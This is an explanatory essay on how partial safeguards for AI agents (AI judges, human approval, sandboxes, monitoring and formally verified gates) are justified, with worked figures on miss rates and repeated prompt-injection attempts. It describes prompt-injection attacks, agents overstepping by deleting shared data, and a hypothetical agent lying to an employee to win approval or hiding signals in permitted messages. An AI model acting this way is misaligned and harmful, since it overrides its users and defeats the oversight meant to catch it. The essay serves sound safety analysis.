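# Justifying partial AI safeguards without formal guarantees

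## What are partial safeguards, and what would it mean to justify one?

Companies that use artificial intelligence add safeguards, which are measures in or around a system meant to prevent harmful output or actions, or to limit the damage they do. Most general-purpose systems are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. An AI agent is one of these models connected to tools such as an email account, a file system or a database, so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent's errors can do more harm than a chatbot's because the agent may send a wrong answer to a customer or erase the customer's records before anyone checks its work.

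Almost every safeguard on these systems is partial, meaning that it sometimes fails and nobody has proved a limit on how often. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for a crime. To justify a partial safeguard is to give good reasons for relying on it anyway, for example by giving the agent access to the database because the safeguard is in place. Whether a reason is good depends on exactly what one claims about the safeguard, and people who argue about AI safety often have different claims in mind.

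### The layers on a deployed system

Refusal training takes place before a model receives a user's request. People rate the model's sample answers, and developers adjust the model so that highly rated answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, become more likely. Developers also construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. The result is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so there is no line of code forbidding bomb-making that anyone could inspect. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new failures, and one crowd-sourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

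An input filter inspects a message, web page or document before the model processes it, and an output filter inspects what the model produces. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes two ways of building them. Some filters apply fixed rules in ordinary code, such as a list of web addresses an agent may read from. Others are learned models that classify text as harmful or harmless. Fixed rules are strict, but people must write them, and they cover only what the writers foresaw. Learned filters handle new wording better, but attackers who study them often get past them.

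If the model proposes an action, permission rules written in ordinary code check it next. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these rules for Anthropic's coding agent. They allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them. Everything else goes to an AI judge, a second language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the bare commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway the verdict.

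OpenAI has built a similar judge for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present it as a replacement for the user's approval. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the judge examines an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, and it can still make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual situations.

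Human approval is the older arrangement, in which code pauses the agent and a person accepts or rejects the action. The pause is reliable, but the person's review may not be, because people tend to trust automated systems too much and pay less attention when prompts are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, but such a high rate suggests that many users click without reading.

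Isolation confines an action once it runs. The action runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that ordinary code enforces from outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace. Isolation also makes an agent less useful, since an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot send an email.

The last safeguard is monitoring, in which code records what the agent did and people or learned models search the record for signs of trouble. OpenAI (2026) lists such telemetry among the controls on the coding agents its staff use. Monitoring cannot recall a message already sent, but it can help people notice the problem sooner. Kim and colleagues found monitoring in all six open-source agents they examined. Only the three coding agents also asked for human approval; the other three were web-browsing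 agents. None of the six used formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement.

Engineers call the combination of such measures defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues define it as layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. They draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and compare the approach to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none is fully effective alone. Some layers lie outside the AI system. For example, controls on the sale of laboratory reagents would hinder someone who had already obtained instructions for a biological weapon. Independence matters because two layers with the same weaknesses add little to each other.

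### One agent and its three safeguards

A wholesale company might have an AI agent that reads the shared inbox, edits files and can delete customer records. A rule list, written in ordinary code, lets the agent read email and edit files in one folder, bars it from the payroll folder, and sends every other proposed action to an AI judge. The judge compares the action with what staff have asked for, then allows or blocks it. If the judge allows a deletion, the agent must still wait for an employee to approve it.

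Two rates describe how well the judge performs. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4% for its own judge. Suppose the wholesaler's judge has the same rates and reviews 10,000 proposed actions in a month, 100 of them harmful. It would stop 83 of the harmful actions, let 17 through, and block about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Lowering one rate usually raises the other. The quick first stage of Anthropic's two-stage judge, used alone, missed only 6.6% of harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, the wholesaler's judge would block about 840 harmless actions a month.

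Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the safeguards are in place. For the judge alone:

residual risk = harmful actions proposed × miss rate × average harm of a missed action

If a harmful action costs $500 on average, and the judge is as likely to miss an expensive one as a cheap one, the expected loss falls from $50,000 a month to $8,500. Without the second condition, the loss could be much lower or higher. Suppose 99 of the 100 harmful actions cost $100 each, and one, the deletion of the whole customer database, costs $40,100. A judge with a 17% miss rate would leave a loss of $1,700 if it missed 17 small errors, but $41,700 if it missed the mass deletion and 16 small errors. The company therefore reserves its employees' attention for deletions.

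A miss rate also depends on the cases used to measure it. Anthropic's 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. The same judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A later, strengthened version missed 7% of the attacks devised by the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Anthropic warns against treating that figure as the miss rate in ordinary use.

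### Accidents and attacks

An agent can cause harm without any ill will. An employee tells the wholesaler's agent to clean up old accounts, and the agent proposes to delete every customer who has not ordered for a year, including those who order only every second Christmas. Anthropic records a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to tidy up old branches (separate lines of work in a software project) and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Anthropic distinguishes such overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action will reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy.

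Attackers can also use the same inbox. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an order in white text in an email to forward the customer list. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real vulnerability of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before Microsoft patched it, a specially written email could expose sensitive data without a click from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, regardless of who wrote it.

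A measured miss rate is a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks. Accidents do not adapt to the safeguard, so if the judge missed 17% of last year's accidents, 17% is a sensible first guess for next year's, provided that the agent and its work stay much the same. After a refusal, an attacker can reword the email and try again, and may need to succeed only once. Anthropic lists one other cause of dangerous actions, a model that pursues a goal of its own. This belongs with attacks here because such a model might also take the safeguard into account when choosing its actions.

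David C therefore recommends that designers put more weight on safeguards that contain no language model. For example, he favours a rule that an agent handling text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the wholesaler's agent would lose its power to delete records whenever it opened a stranger's email, and no rewording of the email could restore that power.

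### Four claims about a safeguard

Calling a safeguard effective may mean only that it works as designed, which inspection and ordinary testing can support. For the wholesaler's approval step, engineers would check that every proposed deletion produces a prompt and that nothing happens before an employee answers. For the judge, they would run a set of labelled cases and count the errors. A safeguard that passes these checks may still protect nobody. In a study Anthropic arranged, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The prompts appeared as designed, but the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the AI judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

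A stronger claim is that the safeguard lowers the rate of harm. Supporting it requires a baseline, either the same work without the safeguard or the same work with the one it replaces. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% among those with the AI judge. This comparison addresses harm directly, unlike a test of the judge alone, but it is limited evidence. The sessions came from ordinary use rather than a randomised trial, another model graded them, and neither percentage is a rate of harm across all use because unflagged sessions were not counted.

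A safeguard may halve the harm and still not make the system safe enough. Deciding whether it is safe enough requires an estimate of the residual risk, a limit on what is tolerable, and someone with the standing to set that limit. The wholesaler might accept $8,500 a month in misfiled invoices but refuse even a small yearly chance of losing its customer database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, in the same announcement that reports the judge's advantage over manual approval. The limits for the most capable models are often vague. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, seldom contain explicit numerical thresholds, and that no established mechanism exists to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A developer can present a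 safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, but someone must still judge whether it is good enough.

The last claim is that the system is proved safe. The evidence for this claim is a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that the system meets an exact specification under stated assumptions. This is realistic for parts of the wholesaler's system. Engineers could prove that the deletion function never runs without a recorded approval, because that function is ordinary code. The proof would not rule out an employee approving a deletion without reading the request. It also would not establish that the system is safe enough, because the specification may leave out the harm that matters most.

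### Guarantees first, or layers now

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to justify high confidence that an AI system is safe. Society already requires rigorous certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and some AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety. The paper argues that tests alone cannot justify this confidence, because testers may miss a flaw that an adversary later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. It would accept either an absolute proof or a sound upper limit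 on the probability of harm, but not confidence without a number that society can inspect and enforce.

The argument for imperfect safeguards starts from how people already use AI systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, proofs of safety do not yet scale to large models, and people keep working without them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began with permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative to a fallible classifier was no check at all. Anthropic therefore holds that its classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". Use and testing also reveal faults that developers can fix. After Apollo Research shared its successful attacks, the strengthened classifier was tested on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and it caught about half of those it had previously missed. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic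 is assessing its own product, and that the other half still got through.

The two camps overlap in both people and views. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and co-wrote the paper on guarantees. That paper applies its strictest requirements only to systems above a threshold of danger. David C expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk, and advises against using language models at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. The hard cases are the systems in between, whose failures would matter and which nobody can yet prove safe.

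## What does a formal guarantee prove, and what does it leave open?

A formal guarantee is a proof about a mathematical description of a program and its surroundings. If the proof is correct, no tester or attacker will find a counterexample within the description. The proof does not show that the description matches the system people use, and most of the dispute about guarantees for AI is about whether it does.

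### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in that model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee does not depend on how developers trained it.

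Most harms are effects on the world, so engineers need a world model to prove that a system won't cause them. Without one, they can verify only relations between a program's inputs and outputs, for example that a dosing program never prints a number above 50. To prove that the program never poisons a patient, they also need a model of what a dose does to a body. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. At the lowest level, the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Higher levels include, in ascending order, learned simulators that nobody can inspect, causal models that human experts have audited, and models proven to simplify the laws of physics faithfully. The highest level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix these levels, with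 a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its customers. A model can also list everything a person might do without predicting which, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in each case.

Specifications form a similar ladder. Near the bottom, people judge the system by intuition, or an AI system interprets rules written in ordinary English, which is roughly how the wholesaler's AI judge works. Higher up, engineers write exact rules for limited properties, and the highest rung would encode everything people might want in every context. A few inequalities can specify that a robot arm must stay inside a box, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, which people dispute in borderline cases, and a model of what readers do with advice. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, such as a list of banned phrases, but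 a substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. Fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs and uses the responses to choose new ones, is at levels 4 and 5. Levels 6 and 7 add an assurance that the testing would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, but a company with a release deadline can test only for a limited time. At level 8, testers also know how much a finite run has left uncovered. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, valid if the world model is right, and a complete proof is the case where that bound is zero. Level 10 requires a proof short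 enough for a person to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

Doubts about the world model carry over into the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for a system that engineers have proved safe within its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then over n steps:

probability that the system stays safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

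Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 for each action of the wholesaler's agent. The guaranteed probability is about 90% over 1,000 actions, but only 37% over the 10,000 actions the agent proposes in a month. The true probability may be much higher, since an error in the model does not necessarily lead to harm, but the proof does not establish that it is.

### A proof about deletions

The wholesaler's approval step shows what a proof can do in a simpler setting. Suppose every deletion goes through a small program, the gate, which keeps a list of approvals. When an employee approves deleting a customer record, the gate adds an unused approval for that record. When the agent asks to delete a record, the gate checks for an unused approval for exactly that record. If it finds one, it marks the approval as used and deletes the record; otherwise it does nothing. The specification requires that, at every moment,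 each deletion so far has its own earlier approval for the same record.

The proof shows that the property holds at the start and that, if it holds after some number of steps, it still holds after the next one. Before the agent has done anything, there are no deletions, so the property holds. If an employee approves a deletion, the list grows and no record disappears, so every past deletion still has its approval. If the agent requests a deletion and a matching unused approval exists, the gate pairs the two and marks the approval as used, so no later deletion can rely on it. If no such approval exists, nothing changes. Any other action, such as reading an email, affects neither the records nor the list. The property therefore holds after any number of steps, in any order.

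Nothing in this argument concerns the language model. The agent may be confused, or an attacker's email may have taken control of it, but all it can do is send requests to the gate, and the proof covers every request. It would still hold if the company replaced the model next year. It does, however, rest on several assumptions:

- The gate is the only way to delete a record. A database password in a file that the agent can read would provide another.
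- Only an employee can add an approval. An agent that controls the employee's browser could click the button itself.
- The gate handles one request at a time. If two copies ran at once, both might use the same approval, and the second could delete a record that staff had just restored.
- The word "delete" covers what the company fears. An agent that replaces every field of a record with blanks has edited the record without deleting it.
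- The compiler, operating system and hardware carry out the code as written, and the proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

The blank record is a gap in the specification. The other assumptions describe the gate's surroundings, and engineers have to support them by inspection and testing.

Such assumptions can hold up well in practice. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cites a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). But the hardware assumption has also failed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their chips.

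### The case for requiring guarantees

The argument for guarantees is strongest for systems far more capable than an office agent. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that ordinary guardrails are only attempts to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent adversary or a person who uses superintelligence to design a pandemic. A layer that stops 99% of attacks may fail completely against an opponent who can search for the remaining 1%. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro therefore want safety proofs that rest on the laws of physics, which no system can break, however intelligent.

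Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A person writes the specification, and a powerful AI system produces both a tool and a proof that the tool meets it. The tool and the proof may be too long for anyone to understand, but a simple program can check the proof. Tegmark mentions a checker that is 350 lines long. People would then have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI system.

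For tools that exist only as neural networks, Tegmark proposes that other AI systems extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark and Ziming Liu tried this on a network trained to add binary numbers. An automated process turned the network into a Python program, and they then proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls it a toy example, and binary addition has an exact specification, which most tasks people give language models lack.

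Tegmark also proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures on its side effects. The drug comparison is more permissive than the talk's title suggests, because drug figures come from trials on patients and allow for some harm. Under such a law, a developer without a credible number could not sell the system, however many tests it had passed.

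### Objections to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs that make a program break its stated rules. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving personal views, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal methods as one approach among several but argues that their advocates claim too much. Even a small language model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the mathematics, but the conclusions would not apply to the real model, where rounding can cause faults.

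According to Hatfield-Dodds, a world model only moves the difficulty to the question of whether the model matches reality, and the effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a complete prediction of a sequence's effects would also need detailed data about the state of a particular body. In 2022, one of the most ambitious simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

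Dalrymple and colleagues offer a narrower version of the DNA example, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could build it with a list of forbidden sequences, without simulating a body. The proof would cover only the pathogens on the list, so the machine would not block a newly designed one.

Engineers who use formal tools already face the same gap between code and outcome. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used one such tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the program, but it could not rule out a defective transistor or show that the rover would land safely. A valid proof may also describe a different machine from the one a buyer receives. Someone using a chatbot over the internet, for example, cannot easily confirm that a published proof applies to the model answering them. Ammann also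 lists this as an open problem for verified systems that pass between organisations.

Defenders of guarantees reply that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, leaving out whatever makes a proof impossible, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. Physicists have equations that cover nearly all everyday conditions, and each branch of engineering has simplified models that experiments support. Formal methods were rare when proofs took years of expert labour and attackers had limited skill, but AI is changing both conditions.

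This reply works best for infrastructure such as cryptography, access control and computer chips, where the goal is to enforce a system's own rules under attack. Proving that a system causes no harm elsewhere is much harder. The wholesaler can prove that its database rejects unapproved deletions, but to prove that its agent's emails never cause damage, it would need to model every recipient and every program that might open them.

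Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. But such a system needs to predict only the path its plan follows, whereas a safety proof must cover every path to harm. A cautious model can cover unknown paths by treating them as dangerous, but this rules out many useful actions. The second reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit beliefs are easier to criticise, though they may still be false.

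Some advocates of formal guarantees want developers to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-designed software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using unverified models for those tasks. A tool would also soon become an agent, because someone could ask it for the best next action, send the answer to a robot, and repeat the process.

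### Cheap proofs, scarce specifications

Of the objections to formal guarantees, the one about cost has weakened most. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that it does little harm here if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

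The same change has reached ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source code, and the proofs fill 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

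According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report by RBC-Ukraine, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and then proved that the code meets them. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work exposed faults that conventional testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

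Anthropic's no-crash guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes it as covering 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Almost every program should meet that requirement, so engineers can state it without knowing what a program is for. Meeting it doesn't show that a program does its job correctly, because an image library that turned every picture upside down could meet it too.

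Rules that depend on a program's purpose are harder to obtain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Researchers asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to find the bugs by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. It found eight when given only the source code and all 21 when also given the relevant rule. The comparison probably overstates the value of specifications somewhat, since naming the broken rule also tells the model where to look. Still, the model was much more reliable at reasoning about a given rule than at working out which rule mattered.

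Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, now helps run &Truth, a start-up that builds AI for verifying software. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Barrett is optimistic that methods used to settle famous conjectures can also verify programs. Metz adds that someone must first write the specifications, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application. Even when verified code exists, organisations may be slow to adopt it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that this barrier will outlast the high cost of proofs.

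### A bug beneath the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's 2026 test of what such a guarantee covers. The program was lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

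Testing found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is too large to fit and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes and tries to read n bytes into them. A crafted file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the error.

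Claude also crashed the lean-zip code that reads the headers of archive files. Nobody had proved anything about this code. It used the size stated in a file without checking it, and tried to reserve several exabytes of memory, millions of times what an ordinary computer has.

The test is good evidence for verification, since 105 million attempts produced no memory error in the code that the proofs covered. But a fault in unverified code can do as much damage to people who rely on a safeguard as a fault in verified code. An attacker who studies the system has good reason to start with the header reader, which was not verified.

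### A change of plan at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has done the largest part of its work on guarantees in the Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann directs. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most capable AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

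In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools for AI agents to use. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

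Neither reason shows that a gatekeeper is impossible. But a funder that set out to put one in front of powerful AI no longer expects the necessary agreement in time, and companies need some basis for deployment decisions in the meantime. Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The plan also includes monitoring during operation to detect when events stop matching the mathematical model, which Ammann calls defence in depth. The monitor can miss a mismatch, so the guaranteed system would still depend on a partial safeguard.

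### Proving the gate instead of the model

A middle position is to prove properties of the software through which a language model acts, without proving anything about the model itself. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare this with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when operators lose control, whatever caused the failure. They assume that the model might return any action, so engineers must prove that the surrounding software enforces its policy for every action it could receive.

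Moon and Varshney's proof extends the argument about deletions. They define a policy as a condition on the state before an action, the action, the resulting event and the state afterwards. They prove that a simplified model of the program obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that, given matching starting states and the same action, each step in a more detailed model matches a step in the simplified one. Any sequence of actions the agent takes therefore has a counterpart in the simplified model, where the policy always holds.

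Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The verified version lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the checker took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. But PocketFlow has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave frameworks with dozens to future work.

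How much a formal guarantee proves depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. A gate can check whether a file lies inside a folder. But if one of the permitted actions is "run this command", where the command may be any program, the proof shows little more than that a command passed through the gate. Coding agents rely heavily on such commands, which is probably one reason their makers also use sandboxes and AI judges.

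Every external effect must also go through the gate, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A fault in the operating system can break this condition, so they recommend a sandbox underneath. The specification can also be met trivially without anyone noticing. For example, a rule that every file on a list lies in the workspace is true if the program never adds a file to the list. In some runs, the language model left blank a field that the safety rule was about, and the proof checker accepted the result, as did three extra checks designed to catch worthless specifications.

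David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, develop a similar gate for agents that companies hire to attack their own websites and report the weaknesses. Such an agent needs dangerous abilities, but only against the client's servers. Before each action, a monitor checks five conditions:

1. The target is within the agreed scope.
2. The contract allows this type of action.
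3. The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
4. The action's cost, added to the cost of all earlier actions, stays within the budget.
5. Any declared disclosure goes to an authorised recipient.

In their example, the client permits 10,000 requests that read from its own sites, and wants the findings sent only to its dashboard. One page contains a prompt injection telling the agent to send its findings to an attacker. The agent may obey, but the attacker's address is out of scope, so the monitor blocks the request. The central theorem is that, for any finite sequence of actions the agent proposes, those the monitor allows satisfy the contract. Lean has checked the proof, which again goes step by step.

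Even this short brief needed interpretation, because the client wanted tests of all its subdomains and a subdomain may lead to another company's server. Someone must decide whether the tests should cover that server. The theorem also assumes that the monitor receives an accurate description of every action before it happens. David and colleagues present a formal model rather than a tested product, and they keep a layer of unproved AI checks to catch some of what the contract cannot express.

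The formal guarantee cannot cover most of a message's meaning. In the example, the monitor checks the server an agent contacts and the type of request, but not which page the agent asks for or what the content means. The theorem does not cover information hidden inside a permitted message or signals hidden in the timing of messages. Moon and Varshney also exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because judging them means interpreting what the AI system has written.

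For the wholesaler, a proved gate could limit the agent to known email addresses and 50 messages a day, but it could not stop the agent from quoting a customer the wrong price in one of those messages. The agent could also satisfy the approval rule by deceiving the employee who gives approval. Suppose it tells the employee that a major customer's record is a duplicate and safe to remove. The employee believes it and approves, and the gate finds a valid approval and deletes the record. Every step satisfies the specification, but the company loses data that the rule was supposed to protect. Only the AI judge and the employee could have caught the lie, and both sometimes fail.

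## Does a safeguard that sometimes fails still reduce harm?

The wholesaler may still have good reason to keep both the AI judge and the employee's approval, because they stop most of the harm and less harm is better than more. That argument has four premises:

1. The safeguard lowers the chance that an attack or accident does harm, or raises the cost of attacking.
2. The attackers it stops do not all switch to another route that works equally well.
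3. Users and developers do not take on so much extra risk that they cancel the gain.
4. Less frequent harm is a real gain, even if harm remains possible.

Most published tests of safeguards address only the first premise. A judge that blocks 83% of harmful actions in a test does little to protect the company if the fraudsters it blocks then succeed by telephone, or if managers respond by giving the agent six times as much dangerous work.

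### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. It follows that:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. After 1,000 attempts it is 63%, and after 10,000 success is almost certain. A safeguard that misses one email in a thousand therefore gives poor protection against someone who can send emails all year, even though it protects very well against a single email.

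Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on its tests of the model, gives the success rates of prompt injections with one try and with 100. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the test. It took prompt injections that expert attackers devised for a competition, kept some that worked against several models, and used them on agents in 19 scenarios. A single try succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of three Claude models. With 100 tries, the success rate was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

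The formula gives the same 9.5% for all three. Rounding explains part of the spread, since a published 0.1% could be from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the formula turns that range into 4.9% to 13.9%. The other likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to break than others. Suppose an agent faces 100 scenarios, of which 99 are unbreakable and one has a 10% chance of breaking on each try. The average success rate per try is 0.1%, but after 100 tries at each scenario the attacker has almost certainly broken only that one, so the hundred-try rate is 1%. When successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, the formula overstates the danger to the rest.

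Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model for general use, allows the same comparison. The predictions below come from putting the measured success rate per try into the formula.

| Test | Success per try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, using tools | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Mythos 5, operating a screen | 0.82% | 200 | 81% | 29% (4 of 14 scenarios) |
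| Fable 5.1, coding, with an extra filter | 12.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 90% (36 of 40 scenarios) |

The exact match in the mixed tasks is weak evidence of independence, because it rests on five successes in 7,124 attempts. Most successes came when the agent operated a screen, and attacks through tools almost never worked. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each refusal does better on the next try, so p rises as k grows.

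The coding test shows why people can disagree about whether the same safeguard works. An input filter on what the agent's tools return cut the success rate of Gray Swan's strongest automated attacker from 56.87% to 12.80% per attempt. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. The filter would therefore seriously hinder someone with only one attempt but make little difference to someone who could try 200 times without penalty.

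Real attackers seldom have 200 free chances. Anthropic points out that they usually cannot rehearse against the system they mean to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The effect of detection is easy to calculate. Let d be the chance that a failed try gets the attacker noticed and shut out. With no other limit on the number of tries:

chance of ever succeeding = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

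If d is 10%, an attacker succeeds 59% of the time with the filter and 93% without it. If p is 0.1%, the chance of success falls to about 1%, whereas under the first formula success is certain in the long run. Adding a modest alarm can therefore reduce an attacker's chance of success more than a large improvement in the miss rate.

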